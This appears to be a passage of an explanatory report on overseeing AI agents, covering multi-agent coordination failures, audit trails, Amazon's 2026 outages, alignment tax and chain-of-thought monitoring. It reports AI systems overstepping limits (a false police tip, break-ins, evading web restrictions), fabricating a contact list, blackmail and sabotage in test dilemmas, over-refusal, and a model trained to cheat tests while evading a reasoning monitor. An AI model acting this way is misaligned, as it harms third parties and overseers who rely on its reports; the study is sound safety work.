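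Rules and tests are less useful for deciding whether a change is worth making. Honeycomb worries that patching a symptom now takes almost no effort with agents, while fixing the underlying cause takes as much work as ever. Teams may then keep adding patches that pass their tests but leave more code to maintain. In one case, an AI-written change made a program faster but much more complicated. An automatic reviewer warned of a serious fault that could not occur, while a senior engineer objected that the change needed thorough testing and that he would accept the slower original. The team settled on a simpler version with about 80% of the speed gain and 10% of the added complexity.

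## Does supervision help when many agents work together?

In the broadest experiment so far, teams of AI agents did better on average when one agent coordinated the others and checked their work. But a single agent did just as well with about a quarter of the rounds of reasoning, so supervision was worth the extra reasoning mainly on tasks that divide into separate parts. Teams have done less well in newer experiments.

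### How agents lose work between them

Coordination loss is output lost because people or agents duplicate or contradict one another's work, or wait for one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case of duplication. In a planning task set in Minecraft, one agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item in three moves. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

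Agents also contradict each other. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, and all ten attempts failed over whether to round at each step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding every time, but the question fell between two agents' steps, and neither was responsible for settling it.

Mistakes can spread through a team too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with a plausible name, which other agents took as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there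 was no list.

Sometimes no agent checks whether the result is sound. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimated a probability in stages, and the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 types, using records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as agents repeating steps. Another 32% came from misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification, and 24% came from verification. Among the verification failures, checks that accepted wrong output (9% of all failures) were at least as common as missing or incomplete checks (8%), and the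 rest were runs that ended too early (6%).

One run can contain several failures, so the percentages are different if one counts runs instead of failures. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) reports that, in the same data, 53% of runs had misalignment between agents and 55% had verification failures.

These counts don't show whether a supervisor would have prevented the failures. But when Cemri and colleagues gave one agent the final say in one system, success rose by 9.4%. Their runs used models from the GPT-4 generation, which are now far out of date, but some of the same problems persist. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the 14 types to recent failed runs and finds that the most common errors were agents ignoring each other's input and checks that accepted wrong output.

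### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and a similar computing budget.

| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks solved | Extra rounds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | – |
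| Independent | Agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 58% |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns work, checks it and combines it | 46.3% | 285% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 263% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that can also message each other | 45.2% | 515% |

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra processing coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, or about 1.2 times as often. Adding a coordinator removed almost all of that difference. When the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, error amplification by itself did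 not predict how well a team did.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of a coordinator, because the independent team has no step for comparing its agents' answers. A simple majority vote might have caught some of the errors with much less overhead.

Results varied widely between tasks. In financial research, success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a centralized team. In the team, one agent could read company filings while others studied regulation and operations, and the coordinator combined the findings. In the Minecraft task, where each move depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 28.2% with a centralized team and 17.0% with an independent team. On software problems, the centralized team did slightly worse than a single agent.

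Whether the coordinator is worth the extra computation therefore depends on the task and the value of a correct answer. Across all tasks, a centralized team averaged 27.7 rounds of reasoning per attempt, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If those averages hold for financial research, the team would use 2,050 more rounds over 100 attempts and produce 28 more correct answers, or about 73 extra rounds for each additional correct answer. That probably costs little compared with an analyst's time. In the Minecraft task, the team produced fewer correct answers than the single agent despite the extra rounds.

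Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams tend to help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solves more. If the rule is right, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. But the tasks came from only six collections, and the statistical support for the exact threshold is weaker once the analysis accounts for that.

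### Tests on newer models

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their team of agents, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy when asked. They compared the team with a single agent using the same model.

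The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the share of tasks it solved was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where a single agent clearly scored below 45%, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Many conversations ended because the team had used up its computing budget, even though that budget was about four times what a single agent typically needed. In three further tests without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as much text.

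Yang and Shi found that supervision did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, such as refunds that company policy forbids, although this is where it ought to have helped most. However, the policy adviser could not block any action. The coordinator also planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done much better. Yang and Shi cite work by Kang and colleagues in which a specialised checker raised the share of airline tasks that an agent completed on all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points.

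Destefanis and Aste ran 1,902 trials with teams of up to 16 coding agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably improve results. But only that agent's instructions mentioned the role, so the other agents had no particular reason to defer to it. When eight agents shared a task with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, mostly because they had to ask the others for everything.

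Neither experiment used the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger models may coordinate better, but they also need less help.

### What a check between steps adds

Suppose a job has five steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the job succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Each step takes 10 minutes, and a check takes two. When a check catches an error, the agent repeats the step correctly.

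| Policy | Correct results | Average time | Time per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77% | 50 min | 65 min |
| Check each step, catching 70% of errors | 93% | 62 min | 67 min |
| Check each step, catching 14% of errors | 80% | 60 min | 75 min |
| Check only the final result, catching 70% of errors | 90% | 60 min | 67 min |

The last row assumes that the agents redo the whole job once if the check finds an error, with no further check.

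Checking each step cuts wrong results from 23% to 7% if the checks catch 70% of errors. The checks hardly change the time per correct result, so they are worthwhile if a wrong result does any real damage beyond the wasted work. If they catch 14% of errors, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, they add ten minutes and raise accuracy by only three percentage points.

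Waiting for a check can take far longer than the check itself. If each of the five checks sits in a person's queue for an hour, the job takes about six hours instead of one, even though the person spends only ten minutes checking in total.

Checks on single steps also miss errors like the rounding dispute, where each step may be reasonable but the steps don't fit together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Errors are also not independent in practice. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. If only one check is possible before the end, the plan is a good place for it.

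### Which proposed controls have evidence behind them

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, wrote their framework for the Australian government. They list controls that "could in principle" prevent or limit each kind of failure, and leave organisations to weigh the costs. They did not test the controls, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One control replaces free text between agents with a form. In one example, a contractor asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request on in a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the agent ask. Yang and Shi's experiment suggests that a form is not enough. Their coordinator wrote its orders in a structured format, but about 13% of the orders named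 a tool that didn't exist. When Yang and Shi later showed the coordinator the tool definitions, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly, but they did not repeat the full experiment.

Reid and colleagues also propose capping how much each person reviews in a given period. If the queue exceeds the cap, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Anthropic's experiment supports such limits, but Reid and colleagues don't report testing one. A cap also limits output. If every action needs review and the only reviewer can properly judge 40 a day, a hundred agents will produce no more than 40 approved actions a day.

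Routing actions by risk eases that limit. Automatic rules handle minor, reversible actions, and people review those that are unusual, serious or hard to undo. Overman and Bayati's agent learned to do something similar in a simulated test, but nobody has shown that a company's agents can sort their own work as accurately.

The framework also recommends a final check against the user's original request. Spotify's judge does this for code changes, although Spotify had not measured its accuracy. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch. Anthropic did this in an experiment, so the measurement is practical even where the controls it would assess are untested.

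Using models from different companies has worked less well. The agents in AI Village came from several developers, but the belief in the contact list still spread.

### When the coordinator is the problem

A coordinator can hold up the agents it supervises. If it needs two minutes to check each report and every agent reports once every ten minutes, five agents keep it fully occupied, and a sixth only lengthens the queue. Communication also grows quickly as teams get larger. By the curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling a team from three agents to six would nearly triple the total rounds of reasoning. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), computing per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents and rose in larger ones.

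Rong He estimates that each extra layer of agents also loses about 46% of the findings that would otherwise reach the top, partly because about one instruction in 16 sends an agent off target. In return, the top agent sees fewer errors, since it might read 20 summaries instead of 400 findings. A mistake in its working memory can affect everything that follows. Most of the estimated loss is based on how often a research agent mentioned a search result in its next message, so the estimate may not apply to summaries that agents write for each other.

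If the coordinator misunderstands the task, every agent under it may do the wrong work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes an alternative with no coordinator, in which agents publish their findings in a shared store and never wait for a particular agent. The design worked with up to 128 agents, and when one agent failed at every step, the group lost only that agent's contribution. In one test, eight agents that were each absent for two of every five steps still beat every rival system running without absences.

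A shared store can also preserve mistakes, as the empty file in AI Village did. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so that other agents can tell a verified list from one that an agent made up.

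## What do failures cost when nobody can trace them?

A fault does damage until someone notices it, finds the cause and repairs it, so a delay in any of those steps means more damage. People who can't tell which work a fault has spoiled may also have to stop all of it. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it disconnected its internal evaluations from the live internet because it couldn't yet rely on its monitoring to catch misbehaviour. Good records make such broad shutdowns less necessary, provided a person or a program reads them.

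### What an audit trail has to record

An audit trail is a record from which someone can later reconstruct what an AI did and who approved it. For one of the freight company's customs declarations, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Declare shipment 4112 as machine parts | Whether someone asked for the wrong thing |
| Action | The AI entered a duty rate of 3% | What needs correcting |
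| Data used | January's table of duties | Which other declarations relied on the same table |
| Approval | A named reviewer accepted it at 14:05 | Who vouched for it |
| Version | The model and settings in use that day | Whether the fault began with an update |

Suppose the AI keeps using January's table after the duties change. Of the 1,000 declarations it completes each day, 40 rely on the table and 20 of those are wrong. Each error costs $1,500 in fines and delays and $100 in lost income, so the company loses $32,000 a day. A customer complains after ten days, by which time the company has lost $320,000.

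If the records don't show which declarations used the table, staff can't tell which ones are wrong, so they stop the AI for five days while they look for the cause. If the company normally nets $66,720 a day, as it did when it checked only the riskiest 200 declarations, it loses about $334,000. Staff also recheck all 10,000 declarations from the previous ten days at $20 each, for another $200,000. If the records show which declarations used the table, staff can stop only the 40 a day that rely on it and recheck 400 old ones for $8,000. Recording the table saves the company more than $500,000.

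But it doesn't shorten the first ten days unless something compares the table's date with the current date. An automatic alert at the end of the first day would have saved another $288,000.

The same entries help settle who is responsible for the loss, such as the department that maintains the table or a supplier whose update made the AI read the wrong file. The approval entry is weak evidence, because a name in a log doesn't show that the person checked anything. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and an ordinary log would list those commands as authorised. A log that also recorded what the reviewer saw and how many requests she had already handled would give a fairer account of the review.

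Failures are harder to trace when several changes overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. The fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two unrelated faults had begun in the meantime, so users complained of different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes, and it did not correct the routing until 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

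A list of changes would have helped with that fault but might not have explained another. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which they then had to find.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported damage at about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, a roughly six-hour outage kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. These figures may overstate the lasting damage, since some customers probably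 ordered later.

Reports differ on how much AI was to blame. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an Amazon meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning a single change could damage many systems. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and that one contributing factor it listed was new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established. According to Roytburg, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, which summarises a Business Insider report, adds that an internal review identified Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor to the incident on 2 March.

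Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

Amazon also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, traces that rule to an internal email reported by the Financial Times. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats extra senior review as part of the company's response.

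The two accounts of the cause conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who acts on an AI's advice makes an AI-assisted change, even if he writes all the code himself. The briefing note also covered incidents since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covered about a week. If the incident Amazon described was the one on 2 March, the failure involving AI accounted for under 2% of the orders lost on the two days. Amazon's staff could evidently trace the bad advice to an old wiki, but outsiders would need the internal records to decide between the accounts.

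Some failures had more ordinary causes, according to internal documents summarised in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. A rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing, or someone had bypassed it. In other cases, staff needed hours to undo corrupted data.

Amazon responded with a 90-day reset on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called it "controlled friction". According to Particle News, a news aggregator, two people had to review each code change, engineers had to use a designated tool to manage changes, and directors and vice presidents audited changes to live systems. These rules seem to have applied whether or not an engineer used AI, which would explain how Amazon could tighten approvals while denying that it had imposed new ones on AI users.

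The reset could be worth a good deal of delay. If each lost order cost Amazon $3 in profit, the two outages cost about $19.3 million, or $57,500 for each of the 335 systems. If the reset prevented one repeat of both outages, and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, it would pay for itself if it added fewer than 575 hours of work per system. That is more than six hours a day for 90 days, though the calculation leaves out the value of any improvements that reached customers late.

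Judging the result would require the number of incidents and changes before, during and after the reset. A fall in incidents alone wouldn't be enough, because engineers might have postponed risky changes until the reset ended. The two-person review at least resembles the peer review that did better than outside approval in DORA's survey.

### The false police tip and the loss of internet access

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test in which it invented tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that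 Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026), and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the tip in their website's own records, marked as spam and never forwarded (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), so they had stored the evidence for weeks without knowing it.

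The spam filter prevented any wasted detective work, and Anthropic judges the impact of this and similar cases minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some cases involved US government websites.

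Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reported the suspension.

The suspension also stopped harmless tests, which a critic of oversight could blame on caution. But Anthropic made better monitoring a condition of restoring access, so the loss lasts as long as the monitoring is inadequate. With a monitor it trusted, the company could have blocked the bad actions and let the other tests continue. The size of the loss depends on how long the suspension lasts and how many tests need real websites that a simulation can't replace.

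Anthropic had already lost some use of its models that summer. In July it disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. The government technology publication GovTech reported that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed at the time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests and some training.

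At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier also looks for unexpected internet access. Neither signal fits the police tip well, because the test gave Haiku web pages to work on and Haiku misused access it was supposed to have.

### The costs of keeping records

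Storing records is usually cheap. If each customs declaration left 5 megabytes of records and storage cost two cents per gigabyte a month, the freight company could keep 250,000 declarations, about a year's work, for $25 a month. Even if agents saved screenshots that made the records 100 times larger, storage would cost $2,500 a month, a small fraction of what the company nets in a day.

Loss of privacy can be a more serious problem. A complete record of what a hospital's AI did would contain patients' details, and a leak could do more harm than the errors the record helps to trace. Restricting access reduces that danger but slows repairs. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the faulty answers.

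A company can avoid part of this conflict by keeping technical details separate from content. In principle, Anthropic could have found the routing fault by counting short requests that reached servers meant for long ones, without anyone reading a conversation. That count would not have revealed another fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic added automatic tests for unexpected characters to catch that one.

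Reading the records takes far more work than storing them. To find the break-ins, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts from other evaluations with internet access. It discovered a fourth incident, from January, only after assembling those transcripts in August. Investigators needed a record of the connections the models actually made, because the models' instructions said they had no internet access and a log of intended settings would have been misleading.

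Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to get through the flagged ones. Using Claude made the search possible, though Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking.

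Reading a random sample is unlikely to reveal incidents this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of the first 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three incidents. Finding rare errors requires a program that searches every record for particular signs, although random samples are better suited to measuring common ones.

### Why incident counts rarely give a failure rate

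Driverless-car companies can divide crashes by miles driven, but companies that use AI agents have no agreed equivalent. Fortune (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's larger search found four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The rates differ almost entirely because the larger search included many transcripts in which a break-in was never likely.

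Harder tests produce much higher rates. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that in ten of 122 cybersecurity challenges (8%) run by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and hacking problems to solve, so this rate doesn't apply to an assistant that answers customers' emails.

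Anthropic found lower rates when it monitored its Claude Mythos Preview model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs). If a long task takes 100 completions, that could still affect almost one such task in 100. These figures also include only the cases the monitors detected.

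We also can't tell from these cases how many failures oversight has prevented. If a reviewer stops a bad change at Amazon, the online store keeps running and no newspaper reports it. A company that searches its logs will also report more incidents than one that never looks, so a high count may reflect better oversight.

Companies can fill part of this gap by recording the actions they block. Anthropic, for example, could count each escape attempt its classifier stops as a near miss. The count would show how often models tried to escape, but not how much harm they would have done. It would also leave out failures that oversight prevents earlier, such as a mistake an engineer catches when she rereads a change because she knows a colleague will check it.

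## Do safety measures make the model itself less useful?

Developers also build safety into the model, by training it to refuse dangerous requests and to behave well when it works alone. This training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, but how much worse depends heavily on the method. In experiments from 2025, three models lost between 1 and 23 percentage points on the same science test, and at least one newer method appears to avoid the loss. Two other drawbacks are harder to remove. A model whose reasoning people can read may be slower or weaker than one whose reasoning is hidden. And a model that won't help attackers find security flaws may not help defenders find them either.

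### Early measurements of the alignment tax

An alignment tax is the loss of capability, speed or money that comes from making an AI system safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on it to Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 examined whether models trained to be safe were less capable than models without that training.

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that people would rank highly. The training lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced the loss. But the training also made the model more useful, since people preferred the answers of a trained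 version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered the test scores of small models but raised some scores of larger ones.

Later work confirmed the losses and showed that developers could reduce them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback lost some of their ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

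### The safety tax on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers teach it to do this with extra training on problems in subjects such as mathematics, which can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested s1.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary model it was built from.

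Huang and colleagues then tried to restore its safety with two sets of 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal paired every harmful question with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contained long reasoning about each question.

| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
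| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by seven points. Nearly half of that drop came from three questions, because one of the tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions but counts as much in the average as a test with 500.

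In two more models, the result depended heavily on how well the examples matched the model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score on a test of PhD-level science by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, derived from DeepSeek's R1, by only one point, perhaps because another R1 model had produced the SafeChain examples. But that model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points with SafeChain and gave slightly more harmful answers (30.5%, up from 29.5%). Since LIMO got worse on both measures, a better method could have improved both its usefulness and its safety.

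Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. But their safety stage included no ordinary problems, and every DirectRefusal example trained the model to think briefly. Some of the loss may therefore come from learning to stop thinking early rather than from learning to refuse. Researchers could test this by training a copy of the model on equally brief answers to harmless questions.

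A newer method avoids separate stages. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety examples and ordinary problems together. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. If the direction that improves safety (s) partly opposes the one that improves reasoning (r), so that s · r is negative, the method removes the opposing part:

corrected s = s − (s · r / |r|²) r

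Suppose the step that improves safety is three units east and one unit south, while reasoning improves towards the north. The method drops the unit south and keeps the three units east. The model becomes safe a little more slowly, but its reasoning doesn't get worse.

This guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps, and it protects only the abilities that the ordinary problems exercise. Sun and colleagues also favour problems that conflict least with the safety training, which preserves more of each safety step but may leave out the abilities that most need protection. They report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. If other researchers get the same result, most of the loss that Huang measured came from a crude method.

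### Teaching a model why

The tests above mostly concern questions that a model should refuse to answer, but an agent can also do harm without being asked to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient examples, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave advice. These examples worked as well as a set of AI dilemmas 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader safety assessment.

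Kutasov and colleagues do not report how this training affected scores in coding, mathematics or other ordinary work, so their results can't show whether it carried an alignment tax. A smaller training set is probably less likely to disturb other abilities, but only measurement could confirm that. Ordinary benchmarks would also miss the training's benefit, because sabotaging a rival's research doesn't lower a model's score on a mathematics test.

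### Refusals and filters

Many companies also run a filter, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless work, but both problems shrank sharply between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. By January 2026, according to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a new version refused 0.05% of traffic, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%.

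Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the share of harmless requests refused should be lower still. But a low average across all users can include a few who are refused often. If every refusal fell on biologists, and biologists sent 1% of requests, the filter would block 5% of their requests.

Counting wrongful refusals also requires agreement on what is harmful. Huang and colleagues use a request for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word" as an example of a harmful question. A translator would consider a refusal a fault, and so would most people learning Spanish. When such refusals count as successes in a safety score, some of the measured gain in safety is a loss of usefulness.

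A model can also hold back without refusing. In one of Kutasov's training examples, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the wait for approval. The answer in the example declines to name a new figure. It recommends letting software take reversible, low-impact measures at once and keeping human approval for those that could cut off customers. That may be better advice than a number, but it isn't what the architect asked for, and a count of refusals would not include it.

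### What readable reasoning is for

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that a model can do only so much in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step, as a student does with a long calculation. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Another program can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

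*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) appeared more than a year before the argument over Astra. It describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as an opportunity that might not last. The paper accepts that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing.

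OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to test how much a monitor can learn about a model's behavior from its reasoning. In some, researchers changed the model's environment, such as by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken or predict whether its output contained a cheat. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

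A developer can choose a small model that reasons at length over a large model that reasons briefly. The small model can roughly match the large one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax. For example, if the large model writes 1,000 words at 10 units of computing each and the small one writes 8,000 words at two units each, the small model uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000, or 60% more. Its user may also wait longer.

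As with any other check, a safety measure that makes a model less useful is worth adopting if it saves more than it costs. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks and each case costs $10,000, a measure that raises the monitor's catch rate by 10 percentage points saves 10 cents a task. It would be worth adopting if the lost usefulness cost six cents a task, but not if it cost 20 cents.

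OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance, and it measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding. It also found that monitoring improved when it asked models follow-up questions about what they had done and let the monitor read the reasoning behind their replies. A company could ask such questions only when something looked suspicious, so other tasks would need no extra computation.

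### The price of shorter reasoning

Companies pay for every word of a model's written reasoning, so developers train models to write less. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how this affects monitoring. They compressed the reasoning of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and had another model rate how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 before compression to 3.48 after.

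They then retrained the compressed model with a reward for informative reasoning. For each question, the model wrote several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. A chain received a high reward if it made its own answer much more likely than the average chain did. Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and of 20%, 10% and 10% after three others. The average is 30%, so a reader can learn a lot from the first chain about what the model will do. If the probability were 80% after every chain, the reasoning would have no bearing on the answer and the reward would be zero.

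The retraining recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the reduction. So a developer can shorten a model's reasoning without making it impossible to follow, although recovering the rest of the lost monitorability might be much harder.

A model's reasoning can also become misleading. Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model to write programs that passed the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor then caught only 1.4% of the programs that cheated. After they retrained the model, the monitor caught 37.4%, still less than half, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Making the reasoning equally long without changing its content in the same way raised the catch rate to just 3.9%, so the content mattered far more than the length.

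Readable reasoning helps customers monitor a model only if they can see it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that some of Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out by default as of May. A hospital that uses such a model depends largely on the developer to monitor the model's reasoning.

### Astra and the decline in monitorability

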